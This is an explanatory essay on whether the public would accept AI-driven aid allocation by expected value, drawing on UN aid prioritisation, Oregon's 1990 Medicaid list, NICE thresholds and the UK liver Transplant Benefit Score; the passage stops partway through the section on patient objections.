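# Would the public accept an AI that allocates aid by expected value?

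## What it means to allocate aid by expected value, and what counts as acceptance

Humanitarian agencies, welfare offices and health services rarely have enough for everyone who qualifies for help, so they have to choose who comes first. One way is to allocate aid by expected value, which means estimating how much good each option would do, allowing for the chance that it fails, and funding the options expected to do the most good for the money. Artificial intelligence (AI) can already supply some of the estimates, such as where hunger is about to get worse, and any computer can do the arithmetic. It is much less clear whether the people who need the aid, the people who pay for it and the wider public would accept an AI that recommended or decided who gets help on this basis.

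### Benefit ranking and need ranking

The expected value of an action is the good that each possible outcome would do, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and added up over all the outcomes. With n outcomes, probabilities p and values v:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A relief flight with a 50% chance of saving 20 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 10 lives. So does a flight that is certain to save 10. Someone who prefers the certain 10 is not choosing by expected lives saved alone, though they may have good reasons.

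Cost-effectiveness is expected benefit per unit of money spent. If an agency funds its most cost-effective option first, then the next, and so on until the money runs out, it gets the most total expected benefit its budget can buy, as long as it can split the options finely enough.

Allocating aid by expected value requires a common unit of benefit. Counting lives saved works when every option prevents deaths, but not when one treatment prevents deaths and another relieves pain. To compare those, health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by health on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Ten years with an illness weighted at 0.7 make 7 QALYs, so curing the illness for those years adds 3. Preventing the death of someone who would then live ten years in full health adds 10. The weights usually come from surveys that ask people how many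 years of life they would give up for better health, so the unit already reflects some public opinion.

Suppose an agency has $100,000 and two places to spend it. One is a town that its trucks can reach. The other is a besieged district, where children are in much greater danger, treatment costs more, and a convoy has a 50% chance of getting through.

| | Town | Besieged district |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child | $100 | $500 |
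| Children the budget covers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Risk of death without treatment | 5% | 20% |
| Risk of death with treatment | 3% | 10% |
| Chance that the aid arrives | 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected deaths averted | 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 | 200 × 0.10 × 1/2 = 10 |
| Cost per expected death averted | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Under benefit ranking, an agency first helps the people for whom aid is expected to do the most good per unit of resource, so it funds the town, where the same money averts twice as many deaths on average. Under need ranking, it first helps the people who are worst off, whatever the aid is likely to achieve, so it funds the district, where an untreated child is four times as likely to die.

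With no aid, 90 of the 1,200 children would die on average, 50 in the town and 40 in the district. Funding the town lowers the total to 70, and funding the district lowers it to 80. The basic case for benefit ranking is that ten more children die under need ranking, and they lose as much as any child in the district would. The case against it starts from the gap in risk between the two places. If the agency funds the town, a child there faces a 3% risk while a child in the district still faces 20%, so the gap widens in favor of the group that was already safer.

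The district's lower score also comes entirely from the siege. If the convoy were sure to arrive, aid to the district would avert 20 deaths and its score would equal the town's. The children there get lower priority because somebody has closed a road, and many people would find that reason hard to accept. A defender of benefit ranking can answer that half the time the money would not help those children.

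An agency could take a middle position by giving extra weight to deaths averted among the worst off. In this example, a weight of two would make the options equal. Counting QALYs can have the opposite effect. If a child saved in the town gained 50 QALYs, and a child saved in the district gained only 40 because the siege had damaged the child's health, the town's lead would grow from 2:1 to 2.5:1.

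Some real places resemble the district. *Under fire and under pressure*, a review of 2025 by OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work, describes hundreds of thousands of civilians under siege in El Fasher, Sudan. But agencies don't have a figure as exact as the one-half in the example. OCHA reports that funding shortfalls are reducing the collection of reliable data on food and nutrition, and in Yemen the system that tracked displaced people stopped in March 2025. An expected-value ranking needs a baseline risk, a treatment effect and a chance of delivery for every place, and those numbers are likely to be least reliable where the need is greatest.

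### The aid cuts and how the UN chose

Government aid fell more in 2025 than in any other year on record. The OECD keeps the official count, and its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts aid from its member donors at $174.3 billion, down 23.1% after adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Donor countries' humanitarian aid, the part used to respond to wars and disasters, fell 35.8% to $15.5 billion. The OECD projects that total aid will fall another 5.8% in 2026.

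The UN and its partners publish a joint plan and appeal each year, the Global Humanitarian Overview. In mid-2025 they had to cut that year's plan. According to OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025), 298.9 million people were in need, the original plan covered 178.7 million of them, and the cut version gave priority to 114.4 million. Humanitarian leaders and their partners made the decisions country by country. They used need ranking, selecting people at level 4 (extreme conditions) and level 5 (catastrophic conditions) on a five-level severity scale, and gave priority to activities that save lives.

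By April 2026 donors had given $15.98 billion towards the 2025 appeals, according to OCHA (2026), a little over half of the $29.1 billion sought for the shorter list alone. Some form of aid reached nearly 98 million people in 2025, down from 123 million the year before.

OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need and set a target of helping 135 million of them for $33 billion. It gave first priority to 87 million of those, at a cost of $23 billion. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that agencies had reached 95 million people by the end of 2026, while 31 million with severe needs had received nothing. The 2027 appeal is for $37 billion to help 148 million people.

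Officials described these choices in terms of both rankings. Tom Fletcher, the UN's relief chief, spoke of "a triage of human survival" in UN News' *Brutal cuts mean brutal choices warns UN relief chief, launching 'survival appeal'* (2025), and promised to save as many lives as the money allowed. OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* cites the principle of impartiality, under which aid goes first to people in the most urgent distress, and in the next sentence describes efforts to save as many lives as possible. The World Health Organization put more emphasis on benefit, saying it was concentrating on its highest-impact services "to maximise lives saved", according to Free Malaysia Today's *WHO appeals for US$1bil for world's worst health crises in 2026* (2026).

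In the example of the town and the district, the aims of helping the most distressed and saving the most lives would send aid to different places. An official can hold both aims as long as nobody writes the numbers down, but a programmer who builds a ranking has to choose one or state how much weight each gets. Forcing this choice may be the main thing that an explicit expected-value system would change. It could raise or lower public acceptance, because people can argue with a published rule but can also see exactly whom it leaves out.

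The human process has critics too. Lilly and Pearson (2026), in *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, argue that planners often set targets by the money they expect rather than the severity of needs, and that aid workers and even some donors are losing trust in the result. When the 2026 plan came out, 89 non-governmental organisations welcomed the effort to identify those most in need but warned that analysis of severity had reached its limits (*Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, ReliefWeb, 2025). A fair judgement of an AI allocator would have to compare it with this contested process, which it would replace.

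### What aid agencies use AI for

Aid agencies mostly use AI for work that has little to do with choosing recipients. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* reports 20 AI projects at the charity. Its head of research, Jeannie Annan, describes several of them in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (2026), including a mentor that teachers reach through WhatsApp and an assistant for an information service that refugees use. In trials, the assistant's answers met the charity's standards 77% of the time, so a person checked every reply before it was sent. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) reports that the UN refugee agency has an AI research assistant for lawyers who represent refugees, and that another UN initiative uses anonymised phone data to see where people are fleeing after a disaster.

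Other tools could change the inputs to an expected-value calculation without deciding who gets aid. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) is preparing to test trucks that an operator can steer remotely through dangerous areas, according to Geo News. In the example above, such a truck would raise the convoy's chance of arriving, and so raise the district's place in a benefit ranking. The International Rescue Committee is about to pilot a system in Somalia that looks for children missing from census records and adjusts vaccination routes to reach them. Annan says it could cut the cost per child by 25%.

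AI already helps decide which places get aid first. WFP's HungerMap Live combines data on weather, prices, conflict and nutrition to forecast where hunger will worsen. In Somalia, where WFP can reach only one in ten people in need, staff used it to identify the district of Burhakaba as urgent and then gave food assistance to 48,000 people there (UN News, *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families*, 2026). The map covers areas, not households, and does not replace assessment on the ground. Simon Renk, who runs WFP's analysis in Somalia, told UN News that the tool gives the agency stronger evidence for its priorities but does not make the shortage acceptable.

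Any formula or model that ranks or selects households for aid, from a points score to a language model, can be called an allocation algorithm. Many are simple. A proxy means test, for instance, estimates a household's poverty from traits a visitor can observe, such as family size and housing. Newer algorithms use machine learning, and Togo's government used one to find poor people from their phone records. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) describes how such decisions are steadily moving into software and argues that, with budgets this small, prioritisation at scale can't be done manually. The UN's country-by-country exercise in 2025 suggests that this claim is too strong for choices between regions, though it is more plausible for choices among millions of households.

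Most deployed allocation algorithms predict need rather than maximise benefit, partly because benefit is much harder to estimate. An agency predicting need has to know how a household is doing without help. An agency predicting benefit also has to know how the household would do with help, and nobody can observe the same household both ways at once. The neediest household may also not be the one that benefits most. A grant might add more to the income of a poor family with a working adult, who can buy stock and trade, than to that of a poorer family with nobody able to work. A proxy means test would put the poorer family first, but a model of income gains would put it second, which is the outcome Nowak fears from "cold cost-effectiveness".

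Nowak's alternative is a model that would use people's answers to aid dilemmas in six languages to learn how to weigh seven ethical criteria. It would then put households in a queue for a human to review, and it could not reject anyone. So far Nowak has trained it only on simulated answers. Mukesh Kapila argues in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) that AI can make aid delivery more efficient but that nobody can code it to make moral choices. The example of the town and the district challenges that view somewhat, because either ranking takes only a few lines of code, and whoever writes them makes a moral choice, whether or not the computer does.

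### What would count as acceptance

People can accept a decision in several senses, and evidence for one of them may be poor evidence for another.

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or procedure is. A mother in the besieged district might call the agency's choice of the town unfair and still think it had the right to choose. Willingness to comply concerns behaviour, meaning whether people register, answer an assessor honestly, keep donating or refrain from protest. Among people who depend on aid, compliance is a weak sign of approval, because someone with no other source of food will queue for a ration under almost any rule. Annan makes a similar point about technology, that people in crisis have the least power to refuse it, contest its errors or walk away.

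A decision-maker has legitimacy when people accept its decisions as rightful even when they lose by them. Legitimacy is the most demanding of these attitudes, and the answers that matter most come from people who received no aid. Researchers can measure it by asking people whether the agency was entitled to decide, or whether they would respect a decision that went against them.

Political theorists also use "legitimacy" in a moral sense, to mean that the decision-maker has the right to decide. Polls can't settle whether it does, because people may accept a rule that cheats them if nobody has told them how it works. A majority may also reject a rule that treats everyone properly because they think it sends too much to outsiders. Nowak cites a meta-analysis in which people favoured members of their own group by about a third of a standard deviation on average, so a system that copied public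 opinion could copy that bias too. Public attitudes still have some bearing on the moral question. On many accounts, an institution's right to decide depends partly on whether the people under it have a say and a way to appeal, and their complaints are often the first sign that they have neither.

It also matters whose acceptance is at stake. The people who receive aid or go without it have the most to lose and usually the least influence. The UN consulted them for its 2025 plans, with more than 1,100 participants in Yemen and nearly 1,000 in Afghanistan. But OCHA says that when the cuts came, planners relied mainly on those consultations to avoid rushing new ones. Most participants had therefore given their priorities for a larger budget, which is not the same as agreeing to a rule for who loses aid.

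Donors and taxpayers have a different kind of power, because they can stop paying. The OECD attributes the 2025 fall in aid to political and fiscal pressure in donor countries, which is no reason to think a better allocation rule would have prevented it. Still, an agency that wants to keep its funding will care what donors and taxpayers think of its rules. Bystanders neither pay for the aid nor need it. They are the easiest group to survey, and experiments often rely on them. Having no stake may make them more impartial, but it also means they never have to live with losing out under an allocation rule.

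Hardly any system in use has an AI choose between people by expected benefit per dollar while the public understands what it is doing, so the evidence comes from cases that share only some of these features. Transplant services rank patients partly by expected benefit, using formulas that doctors and patients have argued over for years. Cash programmes and refugee rations in Kenya show how people react when a ranking by need leaves them out. Experiments can vary the decider and the rule separately, though usually with participants who have no personal stake in the outcome. One of the most direct public tests of allocation by expected benefit per dollar came in 1990, when the US state of Oregon, without using AI, ranked medical treatments by cost-effectiveness and let its citizens see the list.

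## Oregon's 1990 list of treatments ranked by cost-effectiveness

The states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, and the federal government helps to fund it. In 1987 Oregon's legislature tried to hold down the programme's cost by ending payment for most organ transplants. Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia, and there was a public outcry (Baker, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, 1999). Legislators wanted a way to ration care that they could defend.

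Oregon's 1989 law would give Medicaid to every legal resident below the federal poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. The state expected to add about 120,600 people by the fifth year. If money ran short, it would have to drop treatments from the bottom of a ranked list rather than people. Congress had its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) evaluate the plan. The health advocate Paul Terdal later sent state legislators the OTA's May 1992 report and the federal government's response to the plan (Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*).

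A commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers ranked the treatments. The legislature could choose how far down the list to fund but could not change the order, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan.

### The formula

Fifty groups of doctors and other practitioners matched diagnoses with treatments, such as appendicitis with appendectomy, and produced about 1,600 condition-treatment pairs. The commission then calculated a score for each pair:

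score = C / (NB × D)

C is the treatment's cost, NB is its net benefit (the expected change in a patient's quality of life), and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. The result is a cost per QALY, so the pairs with the lowest scores went to the top of the list.

Net benefit was the difference between two expected values. Clinicians estimated how likely a typical patient was, five years on, to be in perfect health, dead or in one of up to three states of illness, first with the treatment and then without it. The weights for those states came from a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians, who imagined living permanently with various symptoms and limitations and rated each from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). In Terdal's copy of the OTA report, the worked example is surgery for chronic middle-ear disease:

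| State after five years | Quality weight | Probability if untreated | Probability if treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Trouble learning or thinking, and limits on recreation | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Expected quality of life | | 0.721 | 0.962 |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The commission assumed this benefit would last 69 years, which makes about 16.6 QALYs. The surgery cost $1,500, so its score is about $90 per QALY.

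### Why tooth caps beat appendectomies

The commission released a draft list in May 1990. Some of its rankings looked absurd, and the most notorious put capping a tooth above life-saving surgery for appendicitis.

A low price is enough to produce this result. Oregon's score for an appendectomy was $122 per QALY, according to Baker. The other figures here are invented to show the arithmetic:

| | Appendectomy | Tooth cap |
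|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained per patient | 45 | 1/3 |
| Cost per patient | $5,490 | $40 |
| Cost per QALY | $122 | $120 |

The operation does 135 times as much good for its patient as the tooth cap does, but it costs 137 times as much, so the cap ranks just above it. If the cap's price were $50, its cost per QALY would be $150 and it would rank below the operation.

The physician David Eddy defended the method in 1991. Critics had complained that dental caps ranked nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. Eddy replied that they were ignoring the cost, since the choice was between one operation and capping 105 teeth for the same money. He also thought the formula was meant to produce surprising results, since people don't need one to confirm what they already believe.

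DiPrete and Coffman report that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. One example they give is the high rank of treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking. The formula took some account of how much it mattered to fix a condition, because a more serious condition leaves more quality of life to gain, although DiPrete and Coffman thought it measured only the cost. However, the formula set no limit on adding up small benefits, so it would always rank treating sore teeth above saving a life if there were enough sore teeth to treat.

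It is less clear how widely the public shared this view. Baker says that people hated the list, and *Priority setting in health care* attributes the change of method to public outcry. DiPrete and Coffman, who helped run the process, say that public support for it never weakened, but they cite no survey. Before the ranking, about 1,000 people attended 47 community meetings on what the state should value. They gave cost-effective treatments high priority, though some objected to making cost the main criterion. About two-thirds of the attendees worked in health care. Even so, the episode suggests that people can approve of cost-effectiveness as a principle and then reject the list it produces.

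### Reordering by hand

For its next list, the commission grouped 709 broader pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by judgement, drawing on the public meetings. The top category was acute conditions that were fatal if untreated but completely curable, such as appendicitis. The commission used net benefit only to rank pairs within a category, and no longer counted cost. The commissioners then reviewed the list line by line and moved whatever still looked wrong. In 1991 the legislature agreed to fund the first 587 lines.

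The commission's staff thought this last step had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the list before and after and found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. In OTA's view, the commissioners' judgement influenced the final order more than the survey and the clinical estimates did.

### The rule of rescue and the problem of bad data

The medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the urge to save people in imminent danger of death, whatever the cost. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that David Hadorn used the term in a 1991 article in the medical journal JAMA to explain the reaction to Oregon's list. On this account, the list failed because it treated saving a life as just another way to produce QALYs, and people won't let someone die to provide cheaper benefits elsewhere.

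The rule of rescue only partly fits the Oregon case. Charlton (2021), in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, writes that most definitions have three parts: the people in danger stand to benefit greatly, they are identifiable, and the rescuer accepts large losses to others. Coby Howard was identifiable, but the future appendicitis patients on Oregon's list were not, so a more general preference for saving lives, or for helping the worst off first, may explain the anger equally well. Charlton also notes that many philosophers doubt that being identifiable strengthens anyone's moral claim.

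Eddy thought the calculation could account for the problem. If people value living in a society that saves lives, analysts could measure that value with a survey and add it to the patient's own benefit. Baker suspected that these survey questions would be even harder to answer than the ones Oregon had already asked.

The rival explanation is that the data were poor. For the ear surgery, clinicians estimated that an untreated patient had a 15% chance of dying within five years, which looks far too high for an ear condition. Changing that one estimate to 1%, with the other 14 patients in every hundred in perfect health, would lower the net benefit to 0.101 and raise the cost per QALY from $90 to $215. The cost figures were also crude, because the commission sorted treatments into 14 price bands and used the midpoint of each. More than a third of the answers to the telephone survey were inconsistent.

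*Oregon's Medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) tested the lists against published economic studies. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The 1990 list had a correlation of +0.99 with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data, so the commission had applied its formula faithfully, but its correlation with the published estimates was −0.08. The reordered list of 1991 had a correlation of +0.39 with those estimates, so the commissioners' judgement matched them better than their formula had, though still loosely.

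Bad data therefore explain much of the strange ordering, but part of the objection would remain even with accurate figures, because they can also put a cheap treatment for a minor complaint above an expensive one that saves lives. An AI with better estimates would have produced a better list in 1990, but people would still have argued about whether dental work should rank above appendectomies.

### A test for everyone or a better test for half

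An experiment can remove the problem of bad data by telling people exactly what each option will achieve. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer in a low-risk population. The budget could cover either a cheaper test for everyone, saving 1,000 lives, or a more effective test for half the population, saving 1,100.

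Fifty-six percent of prospective jurors and 53% of medical ethicists recommended the cheaper test for everyone. Even among experts in medical decision making, many of whom carry out cost-effectiveness analyses, 41% chose it, although it would save 100 fewer lives. Most participants who chose the cheaper test appealed to equity. Fewer thought that offering a test to half the population was politically impossible, or that saving 100 more lives was too small a gain to justify it.

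The rule of rescue can't explain these answers, since both options save lives and nobody knows whose. A fair lottery also complicates the equity argument. If it chose the half who got the better test, everyone would start with a 10% better chance of being saved than under the cheaper test, so someone who cared only about their own survival should prefer the lottery. Those who chose the test for everyone may have cared about not excluding anyone, or they may have doubted that officials would pick the half fairly. In the second case, they object to the allocator, and a trusted procedure might overcome that objection.

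The jurors were also almost evenly divided, so the experiment doesn't show a public united against maximising. They disagreed even though they had perfect estimates, so better estimates alone won't settle the matter.

### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, and it applied in August 1991 with the reordered list. A year later the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused. It found evidence that Oregon had assumed a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, an assumption that conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. But in its reply, which Terdal reproduces, HHS listed cost among the factors that Oregon could lawfully use.

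The objection was partly to the telephone survey. People without a disability tend to rate life with that disability lower than people who have it do, and the commission had seen this in its own results. Respondents rated using a walker, or a wheelchair they controlled themselves, about as bad as having stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea. Oregon's lawyers argued that the survey had little effect on the list, but when the state replaced the survey's values with a constant, more than 50 treatments moved by at least 50 places, and one moved by 161.

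A better survey could correct that bias, but even accurate weights would leave the deeper problem that saving a disabled person's life counts for less. Oregon gave life with a walker or wheelchair a weight of 0.627 (1 − 0.373). Saving a wheelchair user who then lives 20 years therefore gains about 12.5 QALYs, while saving someone who lives those 20 years in full health gains 20. A system that ranked individual patients by QALYs would put the wheelchair user second, even if the treatment worked equally well for both and both equally wanted to live.

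Oregon's defenders could reply that the list ranked treatments, not patients, so a wheelchair user with pneumonia had the same priority as anyone else with pneumonia. This defense is weaker when the disability is part of the diagnosis. The list put liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, below the funding cutoff, and transplants for other cirrhosis at line 366. HHS, which treated alcoholism as a disability, saw no medical reason for the difference. It also objected to the commissioners' preference for treatments that restore full health, because a treatment can save someone's life but leave them disabled.

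According to Baker, Robert Kaplan, who developed the quality-of-life scale for Oregon, was angry that removing the weights would count against treatments that improve a disabled person's life without saving it or curing the disability. A single set of weights can't give full value both to a disabled person's life and to the relief of the disability. In the wheelchair example, if the weight rose from 0.627 to 0.9, saving the wheelchair user's life would gain 18 QALYs, close to the 20 for the other patient. But restoring the ability to walk for 20 years would then gain only 2 QALYs, down from about 7.5.

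Louis Sullivan, the health secretary who signed the refusal, wrote in the *New York Times* that many disability organisations had sent his department strong objections. He was defending his own decision, but the groups' members stood to lose treatment. Their protest is therefore better evidence of whether affected people accepted the plan than the community meetings are.

Oregon removed the survey data to correct for bias, and the federal government approved the plan on 19 March 1993. The list took effect in February 1994, according to the State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview* (2018). DiPrete and Coffman say that the eleven commissioners, who denied any bias, then had to rely more on their own judgement because they had fewer measures of health. Over 1.5 million Oregonians had gained coverage under the list by 2007, although the funded lines cost about 90% as much as the whole list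 would have.

The objection returned in March 2020, when COVID-19 threatened to overwhelm intensive-care units and US states drew up guidelines on whom to treat first. Roger Severino, who ran the civil rights office at HHS, said the office had received several complaints about these plans and was opening investigations, according to the National Catholic Register's *HHS Clarifies Protections for Coronavirus Patients with Disabilities*. His office issued a bulletin that reminded hospitals disability law still applied and said civil rights laws protect every life from "ruthless utilitarianism", a phrase that DREDF, a disability-rights group, quoted in its own guidance. The National Council on Disability's *NCD letter in response to HHS OCR bulletin* (2020) welcomed the bulletin but asked for more specific rules.

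Oregon defended its list by saying that it ranked only treatments. Hospitals can't defend triage guidelines this way, because the guidelines rank individual patients. A hospital can avoid judging the quality of anyone's life by ranking patients only on their chance of surviving the present illness. Some disabilities lower that chance, so the rule can still give disabled patients lower priority, though it would do the same to anyone with the same chance of survival.

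### How NICE adjusts cost-effectiveness

England kept using cost per QALY, with adjustments. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to pay for, compares each new medicine's extra cost per QALY gained with a threshold. For years the standard threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000.

Public pressure changed how NICE applied cost-effectiveness. After a local health authority in Stoke refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin in 2005, the health secretary questioned the decision and the authority reversed it. Cases like this led NICE to accept a higher price for life-extending treatments at the end of life from 2009, according to *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*.

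In 2022 NICE replaced that allowance with a severity modifier, which gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with the most serious conditions. NICE compares the QALYs that patients can expect under current treatment with those expected by people of the same age and sex who don't have the disease. If patients stand to lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of what they would otherwise have had, each QALY gained counts as 1.2. The weight rises to 1.7 for a loss of at least 18 QALYs, or 95%. Like the weight of two in the example of the town and the besieged district, the modifier is a compromise that moves a ranking by benefit closer to a ranking by need, in this case by a published amount.

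NICE accepts a higher threshold for very rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. It says it cannot apply the rule of rescue, but Charlton argues that its decisions on these drugs match the rule, since they bring large benefits to small groups of seriously ill people while imposing large losses on other patients. She objects that NICE has never fully explained what else would justify the higher price, so it falls short of its own standard of transparency.

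NICE's standard range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY on 1 April 2026. Merron told Parliament in *Prescription Drugs* (2026) that the government agreed to the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. NICE expects the increase to allow three to five more medicines a year, on top of the roughly 70 it already recommends. It argues that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health. At the top of the new range, the severity weight of 1.7 lets a medicine for the most severe conditions cost up to £59,500 for each unweighted QALY it adds.

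Other patients lose health when the threshold is higher. Charlton cites research suggesting that the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £5,000 to £15,000. On those figures, a medicine approved at £35,000 per QALY displaces between two and seven QALYs for each one it adds. Nobody can identify the patients who lose them, because NICE does not know what the health service will give up to pay for the medicine.

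## Transplant livers and kidneys ranked by expected benefit

People who miss out on a donated organ are on a list, unlike the patients who lose health when NICE approves an expensive medicine. NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs in the UK, counted 781 people waiting for a liver in its 2024/25 report, and some of them will die before one arrives. Since 2018 it has ranked most adults on the list by how much longer it expects each to live with the liver on offer than without a transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues believe this was the first scheme to offer organs by a statistical prediction of benefit. Cost plays no part in the ranking because the scarce resource is livers.

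### How the liver score works

Before 2018 the service offered livers to transplant centres by region, and doctors there chose the patient, mainly by need. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says that planners of a national rule considered ranking patients by need, by benefit or by utility, which favours those likely to live longest after the operation, though many of them could have waited. In simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave patients as a group the most years of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*.

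Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the national scheme covers livers from donors who were declared dead by brain-stem criteria, about half of the total. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors still choose the recipient.

The service offers each liver in the national scheme first to patients whose liver has suddenly failed, then to some smaller priority groups, such as people who also need a heart or lung. If none of them can use it, a computer randomly picks one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the list that ranks patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer by their Transplant Benefit Score, and otherwise picks the one that ranks patients with certain other liver conditions by waiting time. The top patient's doctors have 45 minutes to respond, and if they decline, the offer passes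 to the next patient.

The score is the difference between two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

One statistical model, built from the records of people on the waiting list, estimates the patient's chance of being alive on each future day without a transplant. Another, built from the records of people who have had transplants, estimates that chance if the patient receives the donor's liver. Adding up each model's daily chances over five years gives the expected number of days alive, up to a maximum of about 1,826.

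The models originally used 21 characteristics of the recipient and 7 of the donor, and the October 2025 policy lists 16 and 6. Recipient characteristics include age, type of disease, blood tests such as bilirubin and sodium, and, for cancer patients, the number and size of tumours. Donor characteristics include age, cause of death and diabetes. A patient's score changes with every liver because it depends partly on the donor.

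### Why a five-year limit counts against younger patients

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives one aim as increasing the life-years gained from donated livers, but the score ignores everything after the fifth year. These invented patients show the effect:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 30 years | 12 years |
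| Gain over a lifetime | 27 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 years | 5 − 1 = 4 years |

The 30-year-old would gain 16 more years of life than the older patient but ranks second. Both would survive the full five years after a transplant, so their ranking depends only on how long each would live without one. With a ten-year limit, the 30-year-old would gain 7 years and the older patient 9, so the order would stay the same. The 30-year-old ranks first only if the limit is longer than 14 years.

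This order can be defended because, without a transplant, the 65-year-old will be dead in a year, while the 30-year-old has three years in which another liver may come. If one does, treating the older patient first saves both. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, so it overstates what a patient loses by waiting a few months. But Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, says that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some die.

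In 2024 researchers ran the formula on records from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe disease. The formula predicted that both groups would live about 1,600 days after a transplant (medians of 1,599 for the older group and 1,573 for the younger). Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. The median score was therefore 1,317 for older patients and 706 for younger ones. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make these predictions inaccurate.

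Survival after a transplant barely varied, so it had little effect on the ranking. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. A scheme designed to rank patients by benefit had come close to ranking them by need, defined as the risk of an early death.

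They also report that a patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients gain. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

It is less certain that the youngest adults gain the most from a transplant. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, and estimates the gain at 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or more. That method also counts survival only up to a fixed date, so it probably understates the gain for the youngest. Still, the estimates suggest that a longer limit would help patients in their thirties and forties without pushing everyone over 50 to the back of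 the list.

### Cancer patients and the monitoring data

Cancer patients fared even worse under the score at first. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed that the model predicted a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model looks reasonable by itself, so the error shows up only when someone changes a patient's diagnosis and compares the results.

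Transplant doctors defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, and that the new score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. The argument about cancer could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it does not make the model's prediction plausible.

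The service updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped the score from counting whether a patient was in hospital.

In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. The longer record in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, and the move from regional to national sharing came at the same time as the score, so these figures can't isolate the score's effect.

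### What patients objected to

In August 2023 BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that they now waited 156 days longer. The gap had roughly quadrupled, although the headline suggests the wait itself was four times as long. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a complication of cystic fibrosis, had been on the list for two years. Shona McFadyen, who had waited almost four years for her transplant, said young people deserved as much of a chance as older people.

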